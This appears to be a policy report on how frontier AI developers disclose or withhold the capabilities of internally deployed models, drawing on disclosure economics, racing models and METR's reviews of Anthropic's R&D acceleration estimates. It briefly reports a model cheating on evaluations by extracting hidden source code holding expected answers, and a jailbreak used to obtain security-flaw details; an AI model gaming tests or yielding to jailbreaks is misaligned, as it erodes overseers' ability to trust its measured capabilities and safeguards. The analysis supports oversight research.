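# Developer Transparency as a Check on Undisclosed AI Capabilities

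## What AI developers disclose and what stays internal

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They sell access to some of these models and keep others for their own staff. A model is public if customers or the general public can use it, and internal if it is used only inside the company. A company deploys a model internally when its staff use an internal model for work such as writing code, running experiments or helping to build its successor. The internal-public gap is the difference between a company's best internal model and its best public one, measured in ability or in months. Much of what outsiders know about that gap comes from voluntary disclosure, which is information that a company chooses to publish.

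Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. These sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released, and that some staff have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

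METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this worry earlier, in the January 2025 piece *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Safety policy at the time centred on testing a model before release, much as carmakers crash-test cars. METR accepted that such testing suits products whose main danger is to the buyer. But a powerful model can do harm before its release. Thieves can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or it can pursue goals its makers never intended, possibly while still in training. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, and to publish how they decide whether to build something stronger. It also conceded that secrecy about a model gives some protection against theft.

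OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. A blog post, *Beware delaying public deployment*, warns against holding back release unless the developer also holds back development and internal use.

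### One model from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Outsiders normally learn nothing about a model while it is in training. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that early knowledge of a large training run is sensitive business information, which competitors would like to have.

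Internal use can start before training ends. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, and had it for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The version staff use may also differ from the one customers eventually get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal versions that comply with any request, can change experimental code and can launch training runs. Without a release date to work towards, the company can also keep adjusting the model, so there may be no fixed version to describe.

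The next stage is testing, which may include a few outsiders. By 23 September 2026, for example, METR had tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, through an API and had put questions to Anthropic. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Claude model, on tasks whose results a computer can check. METR published this judgement nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November, in wording that Anthropic had been able to review and edit for its own account of the model. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, reads a METR chart as showing that most Anthropic employees already had access to another internal system, known to outsiders only as Model 4, by late September.

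Developers sometimes choose to disclose a model's dangerous abilities before release, when the public cannot yet try the model for itself. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own safety framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did, because with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

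### The channels

Outsiders learn the most about a model after its public release, when the developer has the least control over what they find out. Users complain about problems, researchers test the model, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with other models. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces none of this information, so regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do.

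Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes the model's tests, abilities and safeguards. The card is about the model being released, though it may briefly mention how staff have used that model. Companies also write periodic risk reports, in which they argue how much catastrophic risk their models pose. These reports are less tied to a release, so they can also cover internal models. Some have a public version and a fuller private one.

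Research results can reveal a model that no system card covers. A mathematician at Anthropic solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, working with a research version of Claude that customers could not use. Mills also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. These results made clear that strong internal models existed. But a proof is much better evidence of a model's mathematical ability than of what the model does for its owner in everyday work.

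Outsiders rely on executives' remarks to learn how developers use AI internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code and that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude." Kwon and Casper collect these remarks, along with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such statements are informative but hard to use, because executives seldom name the model, explain how they counted, or give outsiders a way to check the claim.

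Outside evaluators can see more than developers publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could have quietly withdrawn before giving that approval. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has since begun hosting assessors on its premises.

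The two remaining channels are confidential filings and leaks. Developers send the filings to some regulators; California, for example, requires quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. As for leaks, *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* recounts how Anthropic once exposed documents about an upcoming model through a misconfigured website.

### Four things that can stay hidden

A company can conceal four separate things about an AI model: that it exists, how well it performs, what staff use it for, and how much computing power it gets.

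Acharya and Delaney note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI's 2025 mathematics model reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition months before any planned release. The public therefore knew that the model existed and had achieved one impressive result. But people could not tell from those facts whether OpenAI's researchers were using the model to design its successor, or whether it ran on a handful of chips or a large part of the company's supply. By contrast, Amodei's remark about code reveals a use, but not which model does the work or how good that model is.

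Computing use is the least obvious item to disclose and perhaps the most informative. A model can do more when it gets more computing while working on a problem, so a test score alone may understate what a company can get out of it. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what share of the computing they use to run models internally goes to internally deployed models, averaged over a month. A rising share could be a sign that AI is taking over more of the company's research. They also suggest that developers report how long these models work without human steering and what fraction of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Under their proposal, developers would give commercially sensitive figures to a regulator or a trusted third party and leave them out of the public version.

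Current practice falls short of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers' openness, lists the computing power used in training among the topics companies disclose least about.

### Capability indexes and time horizons

Two kinds of number dominate public discussion of how strong a model is. A capability index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The difficulty is that models have not all sat the same tests, and old tests stop being useful once every good model scores near 100%. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets round this by estimating the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together. If models A and B have both taken one test, and B and C another, B's results link A to C. In simplified form,

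expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI, the research group that developed this method, publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models are meaningful. When the index was released, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is described below. The index shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and a model that excels in a narrow area may get a low score. Anthropic's version, the AECI, adds the company's internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon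 from Anthropic's Internal ECI* criticizes Anthropic for sharing the results only as a plot, from which readers have to extract the values.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time to find the 50% point. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty and does not mean that the model worked unattended for two hours.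 An AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do.

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, and METR warned that time-horizon readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and uses a new suite with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a horizon of about a working week for recent models. The update also included work that depends on judgement, and a single measure of capability hides how uneven the results were. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

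### Transparency and oversight

Transparency means that the public can see what a developer is doing, while oversight means that someone with the power to act can see it. People often ask for one when they want the other, and a developer can provide either one alone.

A general-purpose model on the European market comes close to having both transparency and oversight, since the public can use it and the EU's code of practice requires a detailed report on it. Nuclear power has oversight with little need for transparency. Kwon and Casper note that American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, which does not require anyone to publish the data. California's confidential summaries provide a much weaker form of this oversight, because the state receives the company's conclusions without the underlying test data.

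Anyone can read published safety frameworks, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority. In a jurisdiction whose rules begin at release, neither the public nor officials see anything of an unannounced internal model. An outside evaluator such as METR may see a great deal, but it cannot order a company to stop.

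### The claim and its premises

Outsiders heard about the proofs and about Astra, and insiders talked to Mills. These cases give some support to the reassuring claim that frontier developers publish so much that outsiders would notice a large hidden advance, but the claim depends on at least five premises.

1. **Disclosure covers internal models.** Much of it stops at public ones. METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public, and cautions against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable systems.
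2. **Disclosure comes in time.** Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that when progress speeds up, the same delay conceals a larger difference in ability. Patel expects the delay to lengthen too, because release demands safeguards, product design and legal work that internal use does not.
3. **The measures can register the advance.** For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the time horizon depended heavily on how one treated the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that detailed an expected answer.
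4. **Companies do not leave out the telling facts.** The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Part of that fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies, but it is hardly a picture of growing candour.
5. **Someone independent can check.** METR acknowledges that in its pilot it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested.

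Much also depends on what "notice" means. The world learned of a remarkable internal model from the Riemann proof. But judging how fast Anthropic can build the next one would require knowing what else the model does, how much computing power is available, and whether a stronger model is already running.

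## Why a developer would reveal or withhold a capability

Economists have a well-known argument that a company with good news will publish it even when no law requires it, and that audiences will assume a silent company has none. If this held for frontier developers, a large hidden advance would be unlikely, because the company that made it would want to reveal it. The argument depends on several conditions, and AI companies meet some of them much better than others.

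### How silence becomes informative

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If a box has no label, buyers can conclude that it is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. If the seller promises at least six apples, the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers therefore assume the worst quality consistent with the label, and the seller does best by telling them everything. Grossman shows that this result holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyer again, the seller with the greatest incentive to mislead.

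Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which of several pieces of data about a product to show, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

Suppose companies' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Audiences value a disclosing company according to its true capability and a silent company according to the average capability of all silent companies. If every company starts out silent, that average is 5, so those above 5 gain by disclosing. The remaining silent companies average 2.5, so those above 2.5 gain by disclosing too. The average then falls to 1.25, then to 0.625. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until every company with a capability above 0 has a reason to disclose.

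Disclosure in real markets is often partial. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a paper on how buyers judge AI systems, cites food labelling, where makers of nutritious products tend to volunteer nutritional information and makers of unhealthy ones often do not.

### What the argument assumes about AI companies

Grossman's seller makes statements that anyone can check afterwards, such as the weight of a diamond. Grossman contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify. Claims about a public model are like the diamond's weight, since customers can test them from the day the model is released. Claims about an internal model are closer to the doctor's claim, unless an outside evaluator has tested the model or its output can be checked on its own, as a mathematical proof can.

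Buyers of a box of apples can see how big the box is, which limits how many apples it could hold. Outsiders know roughly how good the best public models are, but they have no comparable upper limit for an internal model. They may not even know that the model exists.

Milgrom's result holds only if the buyer can detect withholding, and so can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." No reader of a system card can do that. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest fact reported. If a developer ran a hundred tests and published twenty, readers should assume that the other eighty results are no better than the weakest one published. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* warns that companies can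 select which benchmark results to publish.

Which results count as favourable depends on whom the developer wants to persuade. A developer that wants to impress customers will leave out its low scores, while one that wants to reassure the public about hacking or biological weapons may prefer to leave out its high ones.

### When disclosure has a price

Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of disclosure. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains that this cost can arise because competitors, shareholders or employees use the information in ways that hurt the company. With this cost, a company that keeps quiet may have bad news, or it may have good news that isn't good enough to justify the cost of disclosing it.

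In the numerical example, let every company that discloses pay a fixed cost c, and let T be the capability at which a company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. It gets T − c if it discloses. If it stays silent it gets T/2, the average of the companies between 0 and T. Setting these equal gives

T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

If c is 2, companies below 4 stay silent and audiences value each of them at 2. If c is 5, the threshold T reaches 10 and no company discloses. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives the general condition that T − c equals the average value of the silent companies, however capabilities are distributed.

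A fixed cost is a fair description of an auditor's fee. It fits an AI company's main worry poorly, because a company with a big lead has more to lose by revealing it than a company with a small one. Suppose instead that disclosure costs a share k of the capability's value, so that a company with capability x keeps (1 − k)x. A company at any possible threshold T compares (1 − k)T with T/2. When k is under one half, disclosure pays at every threshold, so unravelling continues to the bottom and all companies reveal. When k is over one half, even a company at 10 would keep less than 5, the average value of a silent company when everyone is silent. No company reveals. (Full disclosure is also possible on paper if audiences value any silent company at zero, but it falls apart once a few of the weakest companies keep quiet.)

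If disclosure has a fixed cost, the companies that stay silent are the weak ones. But with a proportional cost of more than half, the strongest company in the industry stays silent too, so anyone worried about a hidden advance can't treat silence as evidence of weakness.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) shows that a company may withhold more precise information if it costs more to reveal, even though investors would value it more. This would help explain why a developer might announce an impressive result without disclosing the computing power behind it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* records that AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, published its training computation (about 6 × 10²³ operations) in 2024 but withheld the figure in 2025.

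Zhu adds that disclosure may harm a company less over time, which would lead companies to publish later what they withhold now. An AI company might describe a technique freely once its rivals have worked it out. By then, the description would be of little use to outsiders trying to judge the company's current lead.

### When audiences do not know there is anything to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. One of Dye's explanations is that audiences cannot tell whether the manager has any news. A manager with no news cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none.

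Suppose half the companies in the example have no verified test result. They have to stay silent, but their capabilities still average 5. Companies with poor results can hide among them. The threshold T is the point at which a company's own result equals the average of everyone who is silent:

T = [½ × 5 + ½ × (T/10) × (T/2)] / [½ + ½ × (T/10)].

The threshold is about 4.1, so a company hides any result below that. If only one company in ten lacks a result, the threshold falls to about 2.4, because the audience has less reason to think a silent company has no result to report.

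Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI company has anything to disclose. They may not know whether a training run has finished, or whether staff have tested the new model for a particular ability. But in Dye's model, companies hide only below-average results, and a company with a very strong result still gains by publishing it. The model can explain why a company would conceal a major advance only if we add the assumption that disclosure harms the company in some way. The audience's ignorance then makes concealment easier, since nobody thinks less of a company for failing to discuss a model they have never heard of.

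### When investors and regulators want opposite news

A developer's investors usually reward higher capability, but a regulator may respond to the same result by restricting the AI model. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which an outside party can harm the company and is more likely to do so when the news is good. In some outcomes, the company discloses only middling results.

The numerical example can show how this happens. Suppose a company that reveals a capability above 8 faces restrictions costing it 10, at least as much as the capability is worth. Companies above 8 then keep quiet. Their presence raises the average value of the silent group, which makes silence more attractive to mediocre companies as well. The new threshold solves

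T = (T²/2 + 18) / (T + 2),

which gives about 4.3. Companies between 4.3 and 8 disclose, while the weakest and the strongest stay silent together. Nearly a third of the silent companies are in the top group, and audiences cannot tell which ones.

The decision depends largely on whether disclosure would change what the other party does. Smith also covers a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton in which an established company worries about attracting a new competitor. If the competitor will probably enter anyway, the company may as well disclose and please its investors. It has more reason to withhold when the competitor's decision depends on the news. By the same reasoning, a developer gains little by hiding its progress from rivals already working as fast as they can, but may gain a lot by hiding it from a regulator who is waiting for evidence.

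It is hard for a company to keep control of what each audience learns. In *Disclosure or Marketing* (2026), an interview study of companies that sell AI to American governments, one vendor complained that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that freedom-of-information requests can expose what a company tells a public customer.

### Reasons to withhold

**Helping rivals.** Competitors can learn from a safety warning how far ahead its author is. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it gave defenders a reason to act and launched Project Glasswing to help them fix the flaws. Other developers also learned that such a model was possible. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has evidence of a hazard and must decide whether to publish it, knowing that a rival may speed up in response.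 In the model, more advanced laboratories have more to lose, so they publish less often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others.

There is less evidence from actual companies. Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement altered OpenAI's release schedule. But OpenAI has reported that it began targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. If a rumour can redirect a competitor's research, a detailed capability report presumably can too.

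Acharya and Delaney argue that internal models are especially attractive targets for theft because they are the first to gain abilities such as cyberattack and biological weapon design. A published score does not give anyone the model, though it may help a thief choose which company to target. Technical details are more sensitive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* quotes one justification for withholding them, which is that specific numbers might expose trade secrets or help attackers find weaknesses through reverse engineering. Acharya and Delaney want more transparency and oversight, combined with better protection, rather than general secrecy.

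The risk of misuse is a strong reason to restrict access to a model but a weaker reason to hide its abilities. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows that a company can restrict access while still disclosing what a model can do. It published summaries of the model's benchmark performance, kept the model from the general public, and sent the details of unpatched flaws privately to people who could fix them.

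**Work required for release.** Releasing a model can require extra training as well as safeguards, product design and legal work. Patel points out that customers expect skills the developer's own researchers may not need, such as making slides or animated videos, and that training for these takes effort away from research. This helps explain why a company might not sell a model, but not why it would withhold the model's test results.

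**Public and government reaction.** In early June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 to organisations it had vetted. On 12 June it shut off access to both. Masnick (2026) writes that the Trump administration had imposed export controls barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic did not know which customers were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone.

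A jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, had led to this. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had used a series of prompts to get information about a few security flaws, and Amazon had alerted the government. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

A developer could conclude that keeping its best models internal is safer. If Anthropic had not released them, its customers could not have lost access, and a jailbreak would have been less of a public concern. But Anthropic had publicly described the hacking ability of an earlier Mythos model two months before, without facing such controls. The episode is therefore better evidence of a penalty for release than for disclosure. It also suggests that keeping a model internal offers limited protection from a government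 that knows about it, because these controls applied to Anthropic's staff.

### Reasons to reveal, and to exaggerate

Revenue is the most obvious reason for a developer to reveal what a public model can do. Customers will not pay extra for a capability they have not heard of, and Anthropic charged twice as much per unit of text for Fable 5. The unravelling argument works best for public models, because buyers want capability and can test what they are sold.

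Investors also care about models that are not yet on sale, since these are better evidence of future revenue. A company can brief investors privately, but a public result reaches all of them at once, along with potential employees. Researchers often want to work where the most advanced work is happening and to get credit for what they find, and a company that keeps all its results secret can offer them less of either.

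Mathematics is a convenient field for announcing a new capability. A proof earns the developer scientific credit and demonstrates the model's strength, and mathematicians can check it without access to the model. The developer need not reveal how it trained the model or how much computing the proof took. Outsiders should therefore expect to hear about mathematical breakthroughs sooner than about, say, a model that has become very good at designing training runs.

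A company may want its rivals to know how far ahead it is. Ding's model assumes that rivals can still catch up, so news of progress makes them work harder. If they had no chance of catching up, the same news would discourage them, and the company would have a reason to announce its lead and even exaggerate it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". Altman runs a direct competitor, so he had reason to play the model down. Masnick, who has no such stake, places Anthropic's account somewhere between hype and proper caution, and reports hearing from people in the industry that the tool is useful but "not magical". Exaggeration is a problem for the unravelling argument, which assumes that companies tell the truth. If companies can exaggerate without consequence, audiences discount all claims, and a company with a real advance finds it harder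 to convince them. Public release eventually exposes an inflated claim, but this check doesn't apply to a model that stays internal.

Companies also volunteer bad news, which the simple models don't easily explain. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. An AI company that reports its model's misbehaviour may have similar reasons. Such reports are informative, but they do not show that the company has been equally open about its model's strongest capabilities.

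### Will the internal-public gap widen?

Patel expects leading developers to stop releasing anything close to what they use themselves, because the drawbacks of release are growing and the benefits are shrinking. Preparing a product takes time away from using AI to build better AI, and the public may turn against new models if every release threatens the jobs of another group of office workers. Patel also thinks a company would earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models a little more widely.

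Part of the forecast is arithmetic. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. If the public model is three months behind the internal one, the internal model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same three-month gap means the internal model can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long.

It is less certain whether the gap will also grow when measured in months. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by late February 2026, and the public could use a model of that class in early June, at least three months later. This is a loose estimate because the public model, Fable 5, was a newer version with added safeguards, and one case cannot establish a trend.

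Competition could keep the gap small. A company that keeps its best model to itself leaves customers to any rival willing to sell a similar one, and it still has to pay for its next training run. Patel's reasoning is most convincing for a company with a comfortable lead and plenty of money, and less so for two closely matched developers that both need the revenue and fear losing customers to each other.

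Patel's account of costs also contains a tension. Patel argues that the safety problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it should solve before letting a model help build its successor. If companies did all that safety work for internal use, they would already have done much of the work needed for release, and the rest would mostly be tasks such as product design and legal work. A large part of the predicted gap thus depends on companies accepting weaker safeguards for their own use than for their customers', which Patel's proposed rule tying internal use to public release would prevent.

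The public backlash is still mostly a prediction. Patel acknowledges that AI has not yet automated white-collar jobs from end to end, and the June controls were a response to a security concern. A longer wait for release would not necessarily keep outsiders from learning what a model can do, because a company can publish its abilities long before selling access. Patel makes a good case that the gap in ability will grow if progress accelerates, but a weaker one that companies will take ever longer to release their models.

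### What rivals do with the information

Disclosure can make an AI race more dangerous because of what rivals learn from it, although people usually ask for it to make AI safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so choosing less safety helps it win. The team with the highest score builds its AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

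A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the risk under different states of knowledge. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these results:

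| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 1/3 |
| Everyone's capability | 5/12 |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, a leading team that sees a rival close behind also cuts safety to stay ahead. When the teams are less hostile, making capabilities public can lower the risk. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1.5, the risk is about 30% when all capabilities are public and 33% when each team knows only its own.

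The zero in the table has little practical use today because developers test their own systems and know a good deal about what those systems can do. The comparison between one third and five twelfths is more relevant, and that difference is much smaller. The model also leaves out customers, voters and regulators, who might use the information to demand more safety. It therefore gives a reason to worry about what rivals learn, but not about what an independent evaluator learns.

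*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended this line of work to states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. It found that information about rivals can lower risk, because states that discover they are far apart in the race compete less, or raise it, because states that discover they are close have more reason to take risks. Races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage greatly improves the chance of winning. On this account, whether disclosure makes a race safer depends on what it reveals.

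In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. The game leaves out the boards, lawyers and safety teams that influence a real company, but the result suggests that telling competitors they are losing could make them less careful.

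Secrecy can be dangerous too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that have agreed to slow down but can see each other's internal progress only after a delay. A company that breaks the agreement can build up a lead before its rival responds, so a longer delay makes cheating more tempting. A wide gap between developers' internal and public capabilities could therefore undermine agreements that would make a race less dangerous.

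Ding examines a way to inform the people who can reduce a risk while alerting competitors less. In the numerical example, laboratories can also report a hazard to defenders in confidence, for a slightly smaller reward than they would get for a public warning. With this option, the chance that a public warning provokes a rival to accelerate falls from 61% to 8%, and the share of advanced laboratories that report a hazard by either route rises from 18% to 31%. The reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. These gains depend on the rival not learning of the confidential reports.

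## Anthropic's public and private accounts of its own speed-up

A company that chooses what to publish can leave out its doubts as well as its test results, and readers of the published version will not know. Anthropic's estimates of its own AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI tools speed up a company's progress in building better AI, are a rare case where outsiders can compare the public and private accounts. During 2026, METR read both Anthropic's public statements about this factor and much of what the company kept private.

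### The February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Much of the evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model, which Anthropic's report only summarised.

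In its May review, METR found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging such things about their own work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected more broadly that the argument dealt only with full automation. AI could greatly speed up research while people still ran it, which could also be dangerous.

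METR still accepted the conclusion because better evidence had become available since the release of Opus 4.6. METR had tested the model, and nobody had publicly reported that it could automate a key field of research. But this evidence existed only because outsiders could use Opus 4.6. For an unreleased model, METR would have had little beyond the arguments it had just found inadequate. The conclusion also covered only Opus 4.6, although Anthropic's staff were already using the stronger Mythos Preview by late February.

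The February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, because Anthropic had summarised its private evidence instead of printing it with parts blacked out. A reader therefore could not have counted redactions to judge how much was missing.

### A factor of two in August

Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July. The *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the company's policy changes since February. It also covers an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

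By then it was harder to argue that Claude was not good enough to do research. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models were now passing nearly everything on its best task-based tests. Anthropic now had to estimate the speed-up directly, which is much less certain.

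The public version was brief. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems. AI had significantly sped up the company's research, though Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed.

Anthropic's private account of its speed-up was less definite than its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, Anthropic said it had sped up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR worked through the private figures and found that one indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than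 "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because two is also the figure in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version that took effect in July. A model meets the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

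METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public August report said the factor was below two, so its readers would have had little reason to suspect this.

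### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a second document that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the assessment was done. METR's staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude for the work. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information.

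Anthropic showed METR the benchmark scores of unreleased models and the date each became available to most employees. The dates make it possible to place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself, so it analysed Anthropic's own scores.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. The team said it would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 times or near 3 times. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that it applied only to well-specified tasks.

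### How METR measured the change of pace

METR's published case depends mostly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If one plots each Claude model's score against the date it became available, the models up to October 2025 lie close to a line that rises about 15.5 points a year. The question is whether later models lie on a steeper line. In a simple version of the method, the analyst lets the line bend once:

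score = A + b × t + d × s

Here A is the starting score, t is time in years, b is the old yearly gain, and s is the time since October 2025, which is zero for every earlier model. After that date, scores rise by an extra d points a year, so the acceleration is (b + d)/b. METR estimated it at 1.9. Since b is 15.5, d is about 14, and Anthropic's new pace is about 29.5 points a year, nearly double its old one.

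Epoch originally equated five points with a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that conversion also holds for the AECI, the length of task that Claude models can complete used to double about every four months and now doubles about every two months.

METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the 1.9. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include or how to turn test results into scores.

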